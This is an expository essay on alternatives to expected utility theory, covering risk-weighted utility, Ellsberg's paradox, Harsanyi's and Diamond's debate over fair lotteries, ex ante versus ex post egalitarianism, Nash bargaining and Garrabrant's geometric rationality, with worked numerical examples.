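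Buchak therefore requires trade-offs to be consistent only among gambles that rank the events in the same order, which economists call comonotonic. Principi, Wakker and Wang (2023), in *Anticomonotonicity for Preference Axioms*, describe these as the gambles that leave the least room for hedging. Her requirement keeps part of independence. If two gambles give the same result in some event, that result doesn't affect the choice between them, as long as changing it doesn't reorder the events. In Allais's problem, changing the shared result does reorder them. The common 89 percent pays a million in A and B, which is better than the worst result of B. In C and D it pays nothing, and no result is worse.

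Another of Buchak's axioms ensures that the agent's probabilities don't depend on the prizes. If she would rather have the better of two prizes depend on one event than on another, she must have the same preference for every pair of prizes. This rules out a pessimist who thinks a side of the coin becomes more likely to come up when it pays less, which would be a mistaken belief and hardly a rational attitude to risk. The extra weight she gives the worst case must therefore come from something other than her probabilities.

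This shows that a person can violate independence while having consistent beliefs and values, but not that every risk function is reasonable. A defender of expected utility can agree that there is a third question and still insist that r(p) = p is the only right answer, but she would need to argue for that.

### What if the sure million isn't safe?

Money is only a means to other things. Someone who wins a million may still fall ill, lose it all in a lawsuit or have a miserable marriage. Expected utility theory can ignore this complication, because if we set the utility of a million to the probability-weighted average utility of the lives it might lead to, we get the same expected utility as if we had counted each life separately.

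Risk-weighted expected utility doesn't allow this shortcut. With r(p) = p², a lottery with equal chances of utility 0, 1 and 2 is worth 4/9 + 1/9 = 5/9. If we first merge the two lower outcomes into a single prize, worth 1/4 by the same rule, the whole lottery is worth only 4/9. Buchak accepts that her theory therefore applies only to final outcomes, described to include everything the agent cares about.

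Thoma and Weisberg (2017) turned this into an objection in *Risk writ large*. They replaced each of Allais's prizes with a bell curve of possible lives, centred on the prize's old utility (0, 1 or 2), with a standard deviation of 0.2. With r(p) = p², A is now worth 0.887 and B 0.900, while C is worth −0.079 and D −0.073. A no longer has the certainty that made it attractive, and the agent picks B and D, as an expected utility maximiser with these utilities would.

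More caution alone didn't produce the Allais pattern. None of the powers of p tested, from 1 to 10, gave it, and any that made the agent cautious enough to prefer A to B also made her prefer C to D. Even p² is very cautious, since with utility linear in money the agent would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $299. Narrowing the curves to a standard deviation of 0.1 did produce the pattern, for powers from 2.05 to almost 2.9. But the agent would then have to believe there was less than a one in 10²³ chance that her life with the million would turn out no better than she had expected it to be without the money.

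Buchak (2017) offers two answers in *Replies to Commentators*. One is to change the model by lowering the utility of 5 million to 1.3 and making the curves lopsided. Life with the money will then probably be great, with a small chance of going badly, and life without it will probably be fine, with a small chance of being great. With these changes and r(p) = p², the model again produces the Allais choices. Buchak gives the spread of the curves as up to 0.17, but for lopsided curves that number is not the standard deviation, which is only about 0.106. The chance that a life with the million is no better than the average life without it rises from one in 10²³ to about one in three million, which is far more sensible but still much too small, given how often illness or accident ruins people's lives.

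Her other answer is better. Allais's question is a thought experiment, and people who answer it treat the million as safe. If it is safe, their reasoning is sound and her theory accounts for it. If it isn't, they are misapplying that reasoning, and her theory rightly doesn't justify their choice. In both cases the example shows a kind of reasoning that expected utility theory cannot accommodate.

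That saves the principle but makes it somewhat less important in practice. Thoma and Weisberg point out that Buchak herself thinks the two theories recommend nearly the same choices, on plausible assumptions, once all the uncertainty in a person's life is included. If so, people who accept her theory could usually go on maximising expected utility, which is easier to calculate.

There is also a little evidence about whether people reason as Buchak suggests. She cites a 2003 study by Oliver that posed Allais's problem in terms of health, where the prizes are closer to final outcomes. Of 38 people, 14 made the Allais choices, and 7 of those explained both answers. Two gave reasons that fit a risk function, two seemed to be shifting the point from which they measured gains and losses, and three combined both kinds of reasoning. Seven people are far too few to say which explanation is more common.

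### Betweenness

Rank-dependent theories bend the straight indifference lines of expected utility. Another family of theories keeps the lines straight but lets their slopes differ. Its central axiom, betweenness, requires that if two lotteries are equally good, any mixture of them is just as good as either. The rationale, given by Segal (2023) in *∀ or ∃ ?*, is that someone who is indifferent between two options shouldn't care which of them she wins. Betweenness restricts independence to mixing two lotteries with each other. If both are instead mixed in the same proportion with a third lottery, an agent who was indifferent between them may prefer one of the resulting mixtures.

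The simplest example is weighted utility, which the economist Soo Hong Chew proposed in 1983. Each outcome has a utility and a fixed weight. The agent multiplies each outcome's probability by its weight, divides by the sum of these products, and uses the results in place of the probabilities when averaging the utilities. Suppose nothing, 1 million and 5 million have utilities 0, 1 and 1.2, and winning nothing has three times the weight of either prize. Then A is worth 1 and B is worth 1.01/1.02, or about 0.990. C is worth 0.11/2.78, or about 0.040, and D is worth 0.12/2.80, or about 0.043, so this agent also chooses A and D.

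A better-known version is the economist Faruk Gul's theory of disappointment aversion, which gives extra weight to outcomes that are worth less than the lottery as a whole. *An Explicit Representation for Disappointment Aversion and Other Betweenness Preferences* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2018) describes it as one of the best-known alternatives to expected utility.

Segal also proved that if an agent's preferences are continuous and respect stochastic dominance, violations of independence can't be confined to a few mixing probabilities. If she violates independence, there are two lotteries she considers equally good and a third such that mixing the third into both breaks the tie at every mixing probability strictly between 0 and 1.

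### Quadratic preferences

Expected utility scores one draw from a lottery. A quadratic rule scores two. Imagine drawing twice, independently, giving the pair of outcomes x and y a score φ(x, y), and averaging over all pairs:

V = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ pⱼ φ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

If the score is the average of the two utilities, V is expected utility. If it is the lower of the two, V is risk-weighted expected utility with r(p) = p², so this rule belongs to both families. The product of two expected utilities is also quadratic. Epstein and Segal's *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (1992) uses the quadratic form to allow for a concern with fair chances.

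Chew, Epstein and Segal (1991), in *Mixture Symmetry and Quadratic Utility*, identified the part of independence that these rules keep. If two lotteries are equally good, a 70–30 mixture of them is as good as a 30–70 mixture. Suppose the colour of a ball drawn from an urn decides which of the two lotteries the agent gets. She may like or dislike having the draw, but she doesn't care which colour goes with which lottery.

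### When the probabilities are unknown

Everything so far assumes that the agent has a probability for each event. The economist Daniel Ellsberg published a famous case against this assumption in 1961. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws one ball, and the bets pay as follows:

| | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
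| Bet on red | $100 | 0 | 0 |
| Bet on black | 0 | $100 | 0 |
| Bet on red or yellow | $100 | 0 | $100 |
| Bet on black or yellow | 0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people prefer betting on red to betting on black, but also prefer betting on black or yellow to betting on red or yellow. The two bets in each pair pay the same if the ball is yellow, so these choices violate Savage's sure-thing principle. Buchak's theory can't explain them, because under any risk function the first preference implies that red is more likely than black and the second implies the opposite.

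In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed maxmin expected utility, in which the agent calculates a bet's expected utility under each probability distribution in a set and values the bet at the lowest. If the set includes every possible mix of black and yellow, and winning has utility 1, the bets in the table are worth 1/3, 0, 1/3 and 2/3, so the agent makes Ellsberg's choices. Epstein (1999) described the theory as one of the most widely used for behaviour of this kind.

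An agent who follows this rule satisfies independence when the probabilities are known. When they aren't, she satisfies it only if the option mixed into both bets is equally good whatever the colour of the ball, because such an option can't offset the risk in either bet. An option whose value depends on the colour can offset that risk, which may change how she ranks the two bets.

### Dominance and the value of mixing

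These rules treat mixtures differently. An agent who goes by the worse of two draws finds a coin toss between utilities 0 and 1 as good as a sure 0.25. If another coin decides which of the two she gets, the result is worth only 0.1875 to her, so she would give something up to avoid that coin. An agent who goes by the *better* of two draws finds the same toss as good as a sure 0.75. If another coin decides which of those two she gets, the result is worth 0.8125 to her, so she likes the extra coin.

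An agent who uses maxmin can hedge by mixing. A bet on black and a bet on yellow are each worth 0 to her, but if she tosses a coin to decide which colour to back, her chance of winning is 1/3 whatever is in the urn.

| Rule | Respects stochastic dominance? | Mixing two equally good options |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Yes | Makes no difference |
| Risk-weighted, later points of probability count more (p²) | Yes, if r always rises | Never helps, can hurt |
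| Risk-weighted, earlier points count more (√p) | Yes, if r always rises | Never hurts, can help |
| Betweenness | Only with suitable utilities and weights | Makes no difference |
| Quadratic | Only if better outcomes get better scores | Can help or hurt, depending on φ |
| Maxmin | Yes when probabilities are known | Never hurts, can help if they are unknown |

The condition that r always rises excludes an agent who considers only the worst possible outcome. Her r(p) is 0 for every probability p below 1, so she is indifferent to improvements in any other outcome. Easwaran shows how to avoid this indifference by giving the worst outcome infinite weight, so that the other outcomes matter only when the options' worst outcomes are equally good.

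Maxmin has a similar weakness when probabilities are unknown. The bet on black is worth 0, the same as no bet, though the bet can only bring a gain. The agent never prefers a dominated option, but she can be indifferent between it and the option that dominates it. This can't happen if every distribution she considers gives black at least some fixed positive chance.

The evidence on mixing is divided. Chew and colleagues cite a 1976 experiment by Coombs and Huang in which 45 percent of responses violated betweenness, with 59 percent of the violations in favour of mixing and 41 percent against. They wanted a theory that allows both, since a risk-averse rank-dependent agent can never like mixing, while a quadratic one can. Attitudes to mixing also matter in game theory, because an equilibrium may require a player to choose at random between equally good moves, and a player who dislikes mixtures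 would refuse to do so.

Even an agent who likes mixing can't prefer a lottery to its best possible outcome if she respects stochastic dominance, because getting that outcome for certain gives her at least as good a chance of reaching every level of utility. The agent who judges a lottery by the better of two draws values her mixture at 0.8125, which is more than either of its parts but less than the top prize, which is worth 1. Someone who prefers a coin toss to each of its possible results must therefore violate stochastic dominance as well as independence, unless the fairness of the toss counts as part of the result.

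## Can a fair lottery be better than every outcome it can produce?

Schools draw lots for places, and governments have used lotteries to choose conscripts and allocate public housing. Many people think a fair draw is better than just picking someone, even when it doesn't matter who wins. They prefer a lottery to each of its possible results, which no expected utility maximiser can do. The dispute over whether a society may have such a preference goes back to a theorem the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955.

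### Harsanyi's theorem

Utilitarians judge an option by the total well-being it produces. John Stuart Mill, Henry Sidgwick and Richard Hare all argued for utilitarianism, but they took the adding up for granted, according to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, derived a sum from three premises:

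- Each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the expected utility axioms.
- Society's preferences, meaning the ranking that a planner uses on everyone's behalf, satisfy them too.
- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society.

It follows that society's utility function is a weighted sum of the individuals' utility functions. All the weights can be positive if society also prefers any lottery that someone prefers and nobody objects to. Harsanyi's proof was incomplete, but Epstein and Segal note that later authors gave rigorous ones.

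To see where the sum comes from, take a society of two people, Ann and Bob. Let the social value be 0 when both have utility 0, a when Ann has utility 1 and Bob has 0, and b when Bob has 1 and Ann has 0. Suppose a compromise would give Ann utility 0.6 and Bob 0.4 for certain.

1. A lottery with a 60 percent chance of Ann's best state and a 40 percent chance of Bob's gives Ann an expected utility of 0.6 and Bob 0.4.
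2. Ann and Bob are both indifferent between this lottery and the compromise, so society is too.
3. Society maximises expected utility, so it values the lottery at 0.6a + 0.4b.

The compromise is therefore also worth 0.6a + 0.4b, the sum of each person's utility multiplied by a fixed weight. Similar lotteries cover other combinations of utilities. The third step relies on the independence axiom, which rules out society valuing the lottery more highly because it spreads the chances between people.

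Whether this is an argument for utilitarianism depends on what the utilities measure. Greaves (2017), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, describes the main objection, by the economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark. They argue that the theorem is about von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities, and that Harsanyi did nothing to connect these with well-being. The theorem also does not determine the weights, so treating people equally requires a further way to compare their utilities.

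It does restrict anyone who cares about equality. Fleurbaey (2006) points out in *Assessing risky social decisions* that egalitarians can read it as an impossibility theorem. A society that accepts the premises can still dislike unequal incomes, because an extra dollar may add less utility to a rich person than to a poor one. But it can't be at all averse to inequality in the utilities themselves.

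### Diamond's coin toss

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 with an example. A planner has one indivisible good, and Ann and Bob have equal claims to it. Society is indifferent between Ann having it and Bob having it. Diamond thought tossing a coin for it was better than handing it to either of them, because a toss gives each person a fair chance.

Giving the good to Ann outright amounts to tossing a coin and giving it to her however the coin lands. The fair toss differs only on tails, when Bob gets it instead. Since society is indifferent between Ann getting the good and Bob getting it, independence implies that swapping one for the other on tails makes the lottery no better or worse, so the fair toss is exactly as good as giving the good to Ann. Diamond rejected this swap. His example is compatible with Harsanyi's other premises, because Ann and Bob can both be ordinary expected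 utility maximisers who value an even chance of getting the good half as much as getting it for certain.

People may also like lotteries because they prevent favouritism. Epstein and Segal recall the American trial of Holmes, a seaman who helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge said that the crew should have drawn lots, partly because no other method could guard against "partiality and oppression". A planner who draws lots for that reason can satisfy independence, since favouritism is itself harmful and a lottery is a good way to prevent it. Diamond's example is a problem for the axiom only if the toss still seems better when we are sure the planner is impartial.

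The preference for the coin toss also does not follow from the attitudes to risk that Buchak defends. If Ann and Bob both have the risk function p², each values an even chance of the good at a quarter of its utility. The two chances together are then worth half as much as the good itself, so a planner who adds up each option's value to Ann and Bob should avoid the toss.

### Harsanyi's reply

Harsanyi answered in 1975 that artificial lotteries have no moral value, and that treating them as if they did leads to absurd policies. Suppose the planner tosses the coin and Ann wins. The planner again has one good and two claimants, so if tossing was better than giving Ann the good before, it should be better now, and the planner would go on tossing forever.

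Epstein and Segal reply that the claims are no longer equal after the first toss, because Bob has had his chance. Their planner keeps to the original plan and gives Ann the good. The best choice then depends partly on something that could have happened and didn't. Machina defends this idea with the example of a mother who refuses to toss the coin again.

Harsanyi also asked why a lottery run by officials should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". Chance has already decided what talents people have and who falls ill, so another draw seems unnecessary. He imagined a policy of randomly reallocating everyone's genes, which hardly anyone would consider an improvement.

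Epstein and Segal agree about the genes. In their view, chance has already determined who gets which genes, so a second lottery adds nothing and can even make things worse. They use the example to argue against utilitarianism. Suppose surgeons could exchange organs between people without cost or risk. When someone's kidney failed, society could either do nothing or force a randomly chosen person to swap kidneys with the patient. One person has a failed kidney either way, so a utilitarian who sees nothing else at stake is indifferent. Epstein and Segal's theory favours leaving the kidneys where they are.

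But if nature's lottery counts, we need to know when it stops counting. Suppose an army must draft either a green-eyed person or a blue-eyed one. A rule that drafts whoever has green eyes is also a lottery when seen from before birth. Epstein and Segal's theory doesn't specify the moment from which to measure people's chances, so it can't settle whether the army still needs to toss a coin. Under the theory, the army should toss one if society is indifferent about whom to draft, but much of Harsanyi's disagreement was about whether society should be indifferent.

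### How little fairness it takes

*Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2010) shows that the conflict between fairness and independence arises from much weaker assumptions than the perfect symmetry between claimants in Diamond's example. Suppose someone is dividing money between herself and another person, and finds $8 for herself and $5 for the other at least as good as $7 each. Now suppose a coin toss decides the division, and tails gives her $1,000 and the other person nothing. She would then rather have $7 each on heads, to make up for the unfairness of tails.

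Tails gives the same outcome in both gambles, so independence requires her to choose for heads as she would have chosen without the fair coin. If she chooses differently in even one such case, whatever the amounts, she violates the axiom. She also violates it if she cares about fairness to herself and would take advantage of the other person on heads only because tails treats her badly.

A simple rule that behaves this way adds the square roots of the two people's expected incomes. Someone who follows it prefers $10 for herself and $5 for the other person to $7 each, because the totals are 5.40 and 5.29. If each option is replaced by a coin flip between that option and $1,000 for herself with nothing for the other person, the totals become 24.05 and 24.31, so she now prefers the coin flip that includes $7 each.

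Fudenberg and Levine apply their results to five leading economic models of people who care about others' incomes. The models describe choices without risk, and there are two obvious ways to extend them to lotteries. The first is to calculate the utility of each possible division of income and average the results, but then preferences satisfy independence and give no weight to fair chances. The second is to average each person's income and apply the model to the averages. This allows a concern for fair chances but ignores whether people end up unequal.

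### Equal chances or equal results

The second extension is an *ex ante* approach, which evaluates how well people are doing by their prospects before the uncertainty is resolved. An *ex post* approach uses the results afterwards. Both can give weight to equality, the first to equality of prospects and the second to equality of results.

Epstein and Segal's theory is ex ante. They keep the requirement that a 70–30 lottery between two equally good options is as good as a 30–70 one. They then add that if society is indifferent between two options but some people prefer one and some the other, an even lottery between them is strictly better than either. Together with continuity and respect for unanimous preferences, these conditions force social value to be a quadratic function of people's expected utilities. For Ann and Bob, one such function is

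W = λ(U_Ann² + U_Bob²) + 2 × U_Ann × U_Bob,

where λ is at least 0 and less than 1. If λ is 0.5 and the good has utility 1, giving it to Ann is worth 0.5 and tossing for it is worth 0.75. As λ approaches 1, the formula approaches the square of the sum, which ranks options as a utilitarian would. At λ = 0, it ranks them by the product of the two expected utilities, known as the Nash product.

In *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem*, Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2009) reach another ex ante theory through a thought experiment of Harsanyi's. An impartial observer imagines that she doesn't know which member of society she will be. She faces two kinds of chance. "Accidents of birth" determine who she is, and "life chances" are the risks that this person then faces. The observer has an even chance of getting the good if the planner gives it to Ann, because she may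 be Ann. She also has an even chance if the planner tosses a coin, whoever she turns out to be.

Harsanyi's axioms make these two situations equivalent. Grant and colleagues instead require the observer to satisfy independence only for accidents of birth, and each individual to satisfy it only for life chances. With mild further conditions, and if the observer is equally likely to be any of n people, she values a policy at

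V = (1/n) × [φ₁(U₁) + φ₂(U₂) + … + φₙ(Uₙ)],

where Uᵢ is person i's expected utility and each φᵢ is an increasing function. The functions curve downwards, as a square root does, if and only if she likes life chances at least as much as accidents of birth. If she is indifferent between the two, she is a utilitarian. So the formula turns the quarrel between Harsanyi and Diamond into a question about whether real chances matter more than imaginary ones.

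The observer's preferences don't always support Diamond's view. If people hate living with risk, and the observer hardly minds not knowing which of them she will be, she may prefer a society in which birth settles everyone's fate. Leaving people's futures open would then count against a policy.

Fleurbaey's theory is ex post. For each state of the world, we find the level of utility that would be just as good if everyone had it. He calls this the equal-equivalent, and it is below the average if we dislike inequality. A prospect is worth the expected value of this number:

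V = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + pₘeₘ,

where pₛ is the probability of state s and eₛ is its equal-equivalent.

We can compare the approaches by using square roots in both. The ex post planner averages the square roots of people's utilities in each state, squares the result, and then takes the expectation over states. The ex ante planner averages the square roots of people's *expected* utilities and squares the result. Fleurbaey takes the three prospects below from earlier work by Broome and others.

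| Prospect | Heads (Ann, Bob) | Tails (Ann, Bob) | Average utility | Ex ante value | Ex post value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann gets the good | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Toss for the good | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Both get one or neither does | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Utilitarians are indifferent among all three. The ex ante planner is indifferent between the last two, because Ann and Bob each have an even chance of winning in both. The ex post planner is indifferent between the first two, because one person wins and the other loses in both.

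Fleurbaey finds it intuitive that the toss is better than giving the good to Ann, and that sharing the same fate is better still. But the second intuition isn't stable. If 1 means living and 0 means dying, sharing the same fate means an even chance that both people die, and many people would rather have one certain death than risk that. Fleurbaey suspects that this wish to avoid catastrophes is an illusion, since nobody seems to feel the same way about small losses.

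Averaging the last two columns of the table gives 0.25, 0.375 and 0.5, which is the intuitive order. Some economists have proposed such mixtures, but *Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty* (Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber, 2015) observes that they typically combine the faults of both approaches. A theory that belongs to both families would avoid this, but *Equally-Distributed Equivalent Utility, Ex Post Egalitarianism and Utilitarianism* (Grant, Kajii and colleagues, 2011) shows that with three or more people and some mild conditions, utilitarianism is the only such theory.

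A second theorem by Fudenberg and Levine explains part of the difficulty. Suppose Ann wants to share Bob's fate, so she prefers to win on heads when Bob does. If her preferences between gambles ignored Bob's luck, she would still prefer to win on heads when Bob wins on tails. But then she would be choosing opposite fates, which contradicts her wish to share his, unless she cares about heads for its own sake. Someone who wants equal results therefore can't have preferences about her own risks that stay the same whatever risks other people face.

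The two approaches can also lead to different policies. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that people will do more to rescue an identified person in danger than to prevent a larger number of deaths among strangers. Suppose a rescue would cut a trapped miner's risk of death from 90 percent to 40 percent, while the same money spent on prevention would cut the risk for each of 1,000 other people from 1 percent to 0.94 percent. Prevention saves 0.6 lives on average and the rescue saves 0.5. A planner who counts deaths afterwards chooses prevention, but one who adds the square roots of people's chances of survival chooses the rescue, because the miner's chance is so much lower than everyone else's.

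### What each approach gives up

Ex ante theories that favour equal chances violate dominance. Suppose that if Ann gets the good outright, the planner can also give her a small bonus, which raises her utility from 1 to 1.1. Society prefers this outcome both to Ann having the good without the bonus and to Bob having the good. Giving Ann the good and the bonus is therefore better than the fair toss however the coin lands. Yet the ex ante planner in the table values that option at 0.275 and the toss at 0.5, and so chooses the toss.

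Fleurbaey and colleagues call dominance the minimal requirement of social rationality, and consider violating it more serious than the problem of repeated tosses. Defenders of Diamond can answer that the description of the results leaves out whether Bob had a chance. But if that matters, it arguably belongs in the description, and then the toss no longer has the same results.

Broome and the economist Peter Hammond took this route. They keep the form of Harsanyi's sum, but they take a person's utility to be whatever that person's situation contributes to the social good, which can include having been treated fairly. Fleurbaey and colleagues find this elegant but too abstract to apply, because Broome and Hammond don't work out how much priority the worst-off should get or how often the resulting policy would override people's own preferences.

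Ex post theories that favour equality can override a preference that everyone shares. Suppose the planner can either toss a coin to decide whether Ann or Bob gets the good, or give each of them a utility of 0.3. Both prefer the toss, which gives each an expected utility of 0.5. The ex post planner values the toss at only 0.25, so it gives them 0.3 each.

Fleurbaey defends this by arguing that the planner knows something that Ann and Bob's preferences leave out. One of them is certain to lose, and would object to the toss if they knew they would be the loser. He asks us to suppose that the planner will give the good to whoever's name is on a slip of paper. If the name is Ann's, this is the same as giving the good to Ann. If the name is Bob's, an impartial planner should find the result equally good. So it shouldn't matter if someone folds the slip so that nobody can read the name. A coin that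 is about to be thrown in a particular way is like the folded slip, since one person is already bound to win.

Someone who agrees with Diamond will resist the step from the open slip to the folded one, because it assumes that if an option is equally good whatever the name turns out to be, not knowing the name makes no difference. That assumption is very close to the principle in dispute.

The argument does raise a difficulty about whose prospects count. Before the toss, Bob has an even chance of winning, but "the person who will lose" has none, and that person may be Bob. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that the rule of respecting unanimous preferences between prospects is incompletely defined, because a person's prospects can depend on how we refer to that person.

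Fleurbaey's theory does respect unanimity when everyone is sure to share the same fate. This creates another problem, because what the planner should do may then depend on people the decision can't affect. Suppose Bob died long ago, and Ann can have a utility of 0.4 for certain or an even chance of 0 or 1. She prefers the gamble. If Bob's life had utility 0, the planner from the table agrees with her, valuing the gamble at 0.125 and the sure 0.4 at 0.1. If Bob's life had utility 1, the planner chooses the sure 0.4, valuing it at 0.666 and the gamble at 0.625. It is hard to see why the choice for Ann should depend on how well Bob's life went.

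### A sequence that makes everyone's prospects worse

The usual reason to prefer an ex ante theory is that it respects unanimous preferences. In *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, Gustafsson (2021) argues that this advantage disappears when the planner has to choose after learning how a coin landed. He targets prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more the worse off their recipients are. A prioritarian applies a function such as the square root to each person's well-being before adding up the results.

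The ex post version applies a concave function, such as the square root, to final well-being and then takes the expectation. This goes wrong even with one person. If Ann can have either a sure well-being of 100 or an even chance of 64 or 140, the ex post version ranks the sure 100 higher, because the square root of 100 is 10 and the square roots of 64 and 140 average 9.92. Yet the gamble gives Ann a higher expected well-being, 102. The ex ante version takes the expectation first, so it ranks the gamble higher.

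Now suppose someone tosses a coin, and then the planner chooses between an equal and an unequal division:

| | Equal division (Ann, Bob) | Unequal division (Ann, Bob) |
|---|---|---|
| After heads | 100, 100 | 140, 64 |
| After tails | 100, 100 | 64, 140 |

Once the coin has landed, no uncertainty remains. The square roots of Ann's and Bob's well-being add up to 20 under the equal division and 19.83 under the unequal one, so the ex ante prioritarian planner chooses the equal division whether the coin lands heads or tails. Before the toss, this gives Ann and Bob an expected well-being of 100 each. Both would have better prospects if the planner chose the unequal division in either case, because each would then expect 102.

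Gustafsson shows that such an example exists for any function that gives priority to the worse off, not just the square root, as long as the planner considers only what is still possible at the time of each choice. The planner could avoid the problem by ranking whole plans from before the toss and sticking to the best one, as Epstein and Segal's planner does. Gustafsson replies that the starting point is arbitrary. If each person who chooses starts from their own first choice, the problem returns when Ann makes the decision after heads and Bob makes it after tails. Starting from the beginning of time avoids this, but it requires assigning an expected well-being to people who might never have existed.

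Sticking to the plan also means that, after heads, the planner gives Ann an extra 40 instead of giving Bob an extra 36. Without it, Bob is much worse off than Ann, and the planner knows this for certain. Someone who became a prioritarian to help people in Bob's position would need a strong reason to refuse him, and the only reason available is that the coin might have landed tails.

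## What happens when several parties' utilities are multiplied instead of added?

When λ is 0, Epstein and Segal's planner ranks options by the product of Ann's and Bob's expected utilities. Nash used this product in 1950 to identify the deal that two self-interested people should expect to reach, not as a theory of fairness. It later became a proposed rule for how a group, or an AI system acting for one, should choose.

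### Nash's bargaining solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considers two parties, such as an employer and a labour union negotiating over pay, who can choose among several deals that would benefit both. Each party's preferences satisfy the expected utility axioms, and its utility is set to 0 if there is no deal, so utility measures what it gains from a deal. The parties can also agree on a lottery between deals.

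Nash then imposes four conditions on the deal they choose:

- Efficiency: they don't settle for a deal if another would be better for both.
- Symmetry: if the possible gains look the same from both sides, they gain equally.
- Scale invariance: multiplying one person's utilities by a positive number makes no difference, since it leaves that person's preferences as they were.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if they would choose a deal from a large set, they would also choose it from any smaller set that contains it. (Despite the name, this is not the independence axiom.)

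Only one rule meets all four, which is to choose the deal with the highest product of gains.

To see why, we can rescale the utilities so that each person gains 1 from that deal. Then no deal has gains that add up to more than 2. Suppose one gave gains of 1.8 and 0.4. A lottery with a 10 percent chance of that deal and a 90 percent chance of the original would give expected gains of 1.08 and 0.94. Their product is about 1.015, which is more than 1, so the original deal wouldn't have had the highest product. We can then add deals until the set is symmetric, keeping every total at 2 or below. By symmetry and efficiency, the two people choose gains of 1 each from this larger set, and by the last condition they choose the same deal from the original set.

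Nash illustrates the rule with two people who barter. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack, so if Bill kept it, their gains would be 14 and 4. The total would rise from 17 to 18, but the product would fall to 56. Handing over the ball reduces Bill's gain by a seventh and increases Jack's by a quarter. The product rises whenever one person's gain grows by a larger factor than the other's shrinks, so the rule favours balanced gains.

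Adding utilities also requires a common scale. If we tripled all of Jack's numbers, his preferences would stay the same, but maximising the sum would now mean giving him the ball. Maximising the product leads to the same trade on either scale.

The last of Nash's conditions is open to doubt. Suppose two people can divide one unit of gain as they like, and they take half each. Then a new rule caps the second person's gain at 0.5. The even split is still possible, so by Nash's condition they still choose it, even though the second person now gets her largest possible gain and the first gets only half of his. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) uses different axioms to derive a solution in which each person gets the same fraction of their largest possible gain. Here the first person would gain 2/3 and the second 1/3.

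Nash states the independence axiom in the same paper as a condition on each bargainer, but the pair's choices can still violate it. Nash noticed that a fair bargain might be an agreement to let chance decide who gains, whereas an expected utility maximiser never strictly prefers a lottery to every one of its outcomes.

### Expected utilities first, then the product

The AI alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant, in *Geometric Rationality* (2022), a series of essays, turned the product into a theory of how an agent may rank lotteries. The agent gives a lottery L the value

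V(L) = E₁(L)^w₁ × E₂(L)^w₂ × … × Eₙ(L)^wₙ,

where Eᵢ(L) is party i's expected utility from the lottery and the weights w add up to 1. This is a weighted geometric mean. With one party, it is ordinary expected utility.

The agent can violate independence because she averages each party's utility over the possible outcomes before multiplying across parties. If she multiplied first, she would have a single number for each outcome. Maximising the average of those numbers is expected utility maximisation with the product as the utility function, so it satisfies independence. Kelly betting, a rule for sizing bets that Garrabrant groups with multiplying expected utilities, also satisfies independence because it maximises the expected logarithm of wealth.

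Garrabrant's main example is a married couple, Alice and Bob, who are deciding where to live for the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob may also get a job offer in California, which would suit him far better than either city and which Alice likes about as much as Boston. Suppose their utilities are as in the first three rows of the table and the two have equal weight, so the product of their utilities ranks options in the same order as the geometric mean.

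| | Bob | Alice | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Boston | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| California | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Coin toss between Atlanta and Boston | 2.5 | 2 | 5 |
| 80% chance of California, otherwise Atlanta | 8.2 | 1.4 | 11.48 |
| 80% chance of California, otherwise Boston | 8.8 | 1 | 8.8 |

The couple prefer Boston to Atlanta if California is not an option, but they prefer Atlanta as the fallback if they have an 80 percent chance of California. These preferences violate the independence axiom, under which a chance of California common to both options should not affect the choice between Atlanta and Boston. A chance of about 6 percent would be enough to reverse their choice. They also prefer a coin toss between Atlanta and Boston to the certainty of either city.

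The reversal comes from the way the product weighs proportional changes. Without California, moving to Atlanta instead of Boston triples Alice's utility but cuts Bob's by three quarters. With California likely, choosing Atlanta as the fallback raises Alice's expected utility by 40 percent and lowers Bob's by only 7 percent. Bob is already doing well in expectation, so he can afford to give way. (Whether he should still give way once California has fallen through is a separate question.)

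Multiplying the utilities before averaging removes both violations. The coin toss is then worth 3.5, which is less than Boston, and Boston is the better fallback, with a value of 8.8 against 8.6.

Garrabrant's argument for the rule, in *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism* (2022), starts from an observer like Harsanyi's, who doesn't know which person she will be. A utilitarian observer maximises the average of people's expected utilities, and an egalitarian one maximises the lowest. Both need a common scale for different people's utilities. Garrabrant shows that once everyone's weight and zero point are settled, there is a scale on which both observers choose the option with the highest weighted product.

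Nash's proof rescales utilities so that everyone gets 1 from the option with the highest product of utilities. On this scale, no option gives an average above 1, so a utilitarian can't do better than that option. An egalitarian, who maximizes the smallest utility, can't do better either, because giving everyone more than 1 would raise the average above 1.

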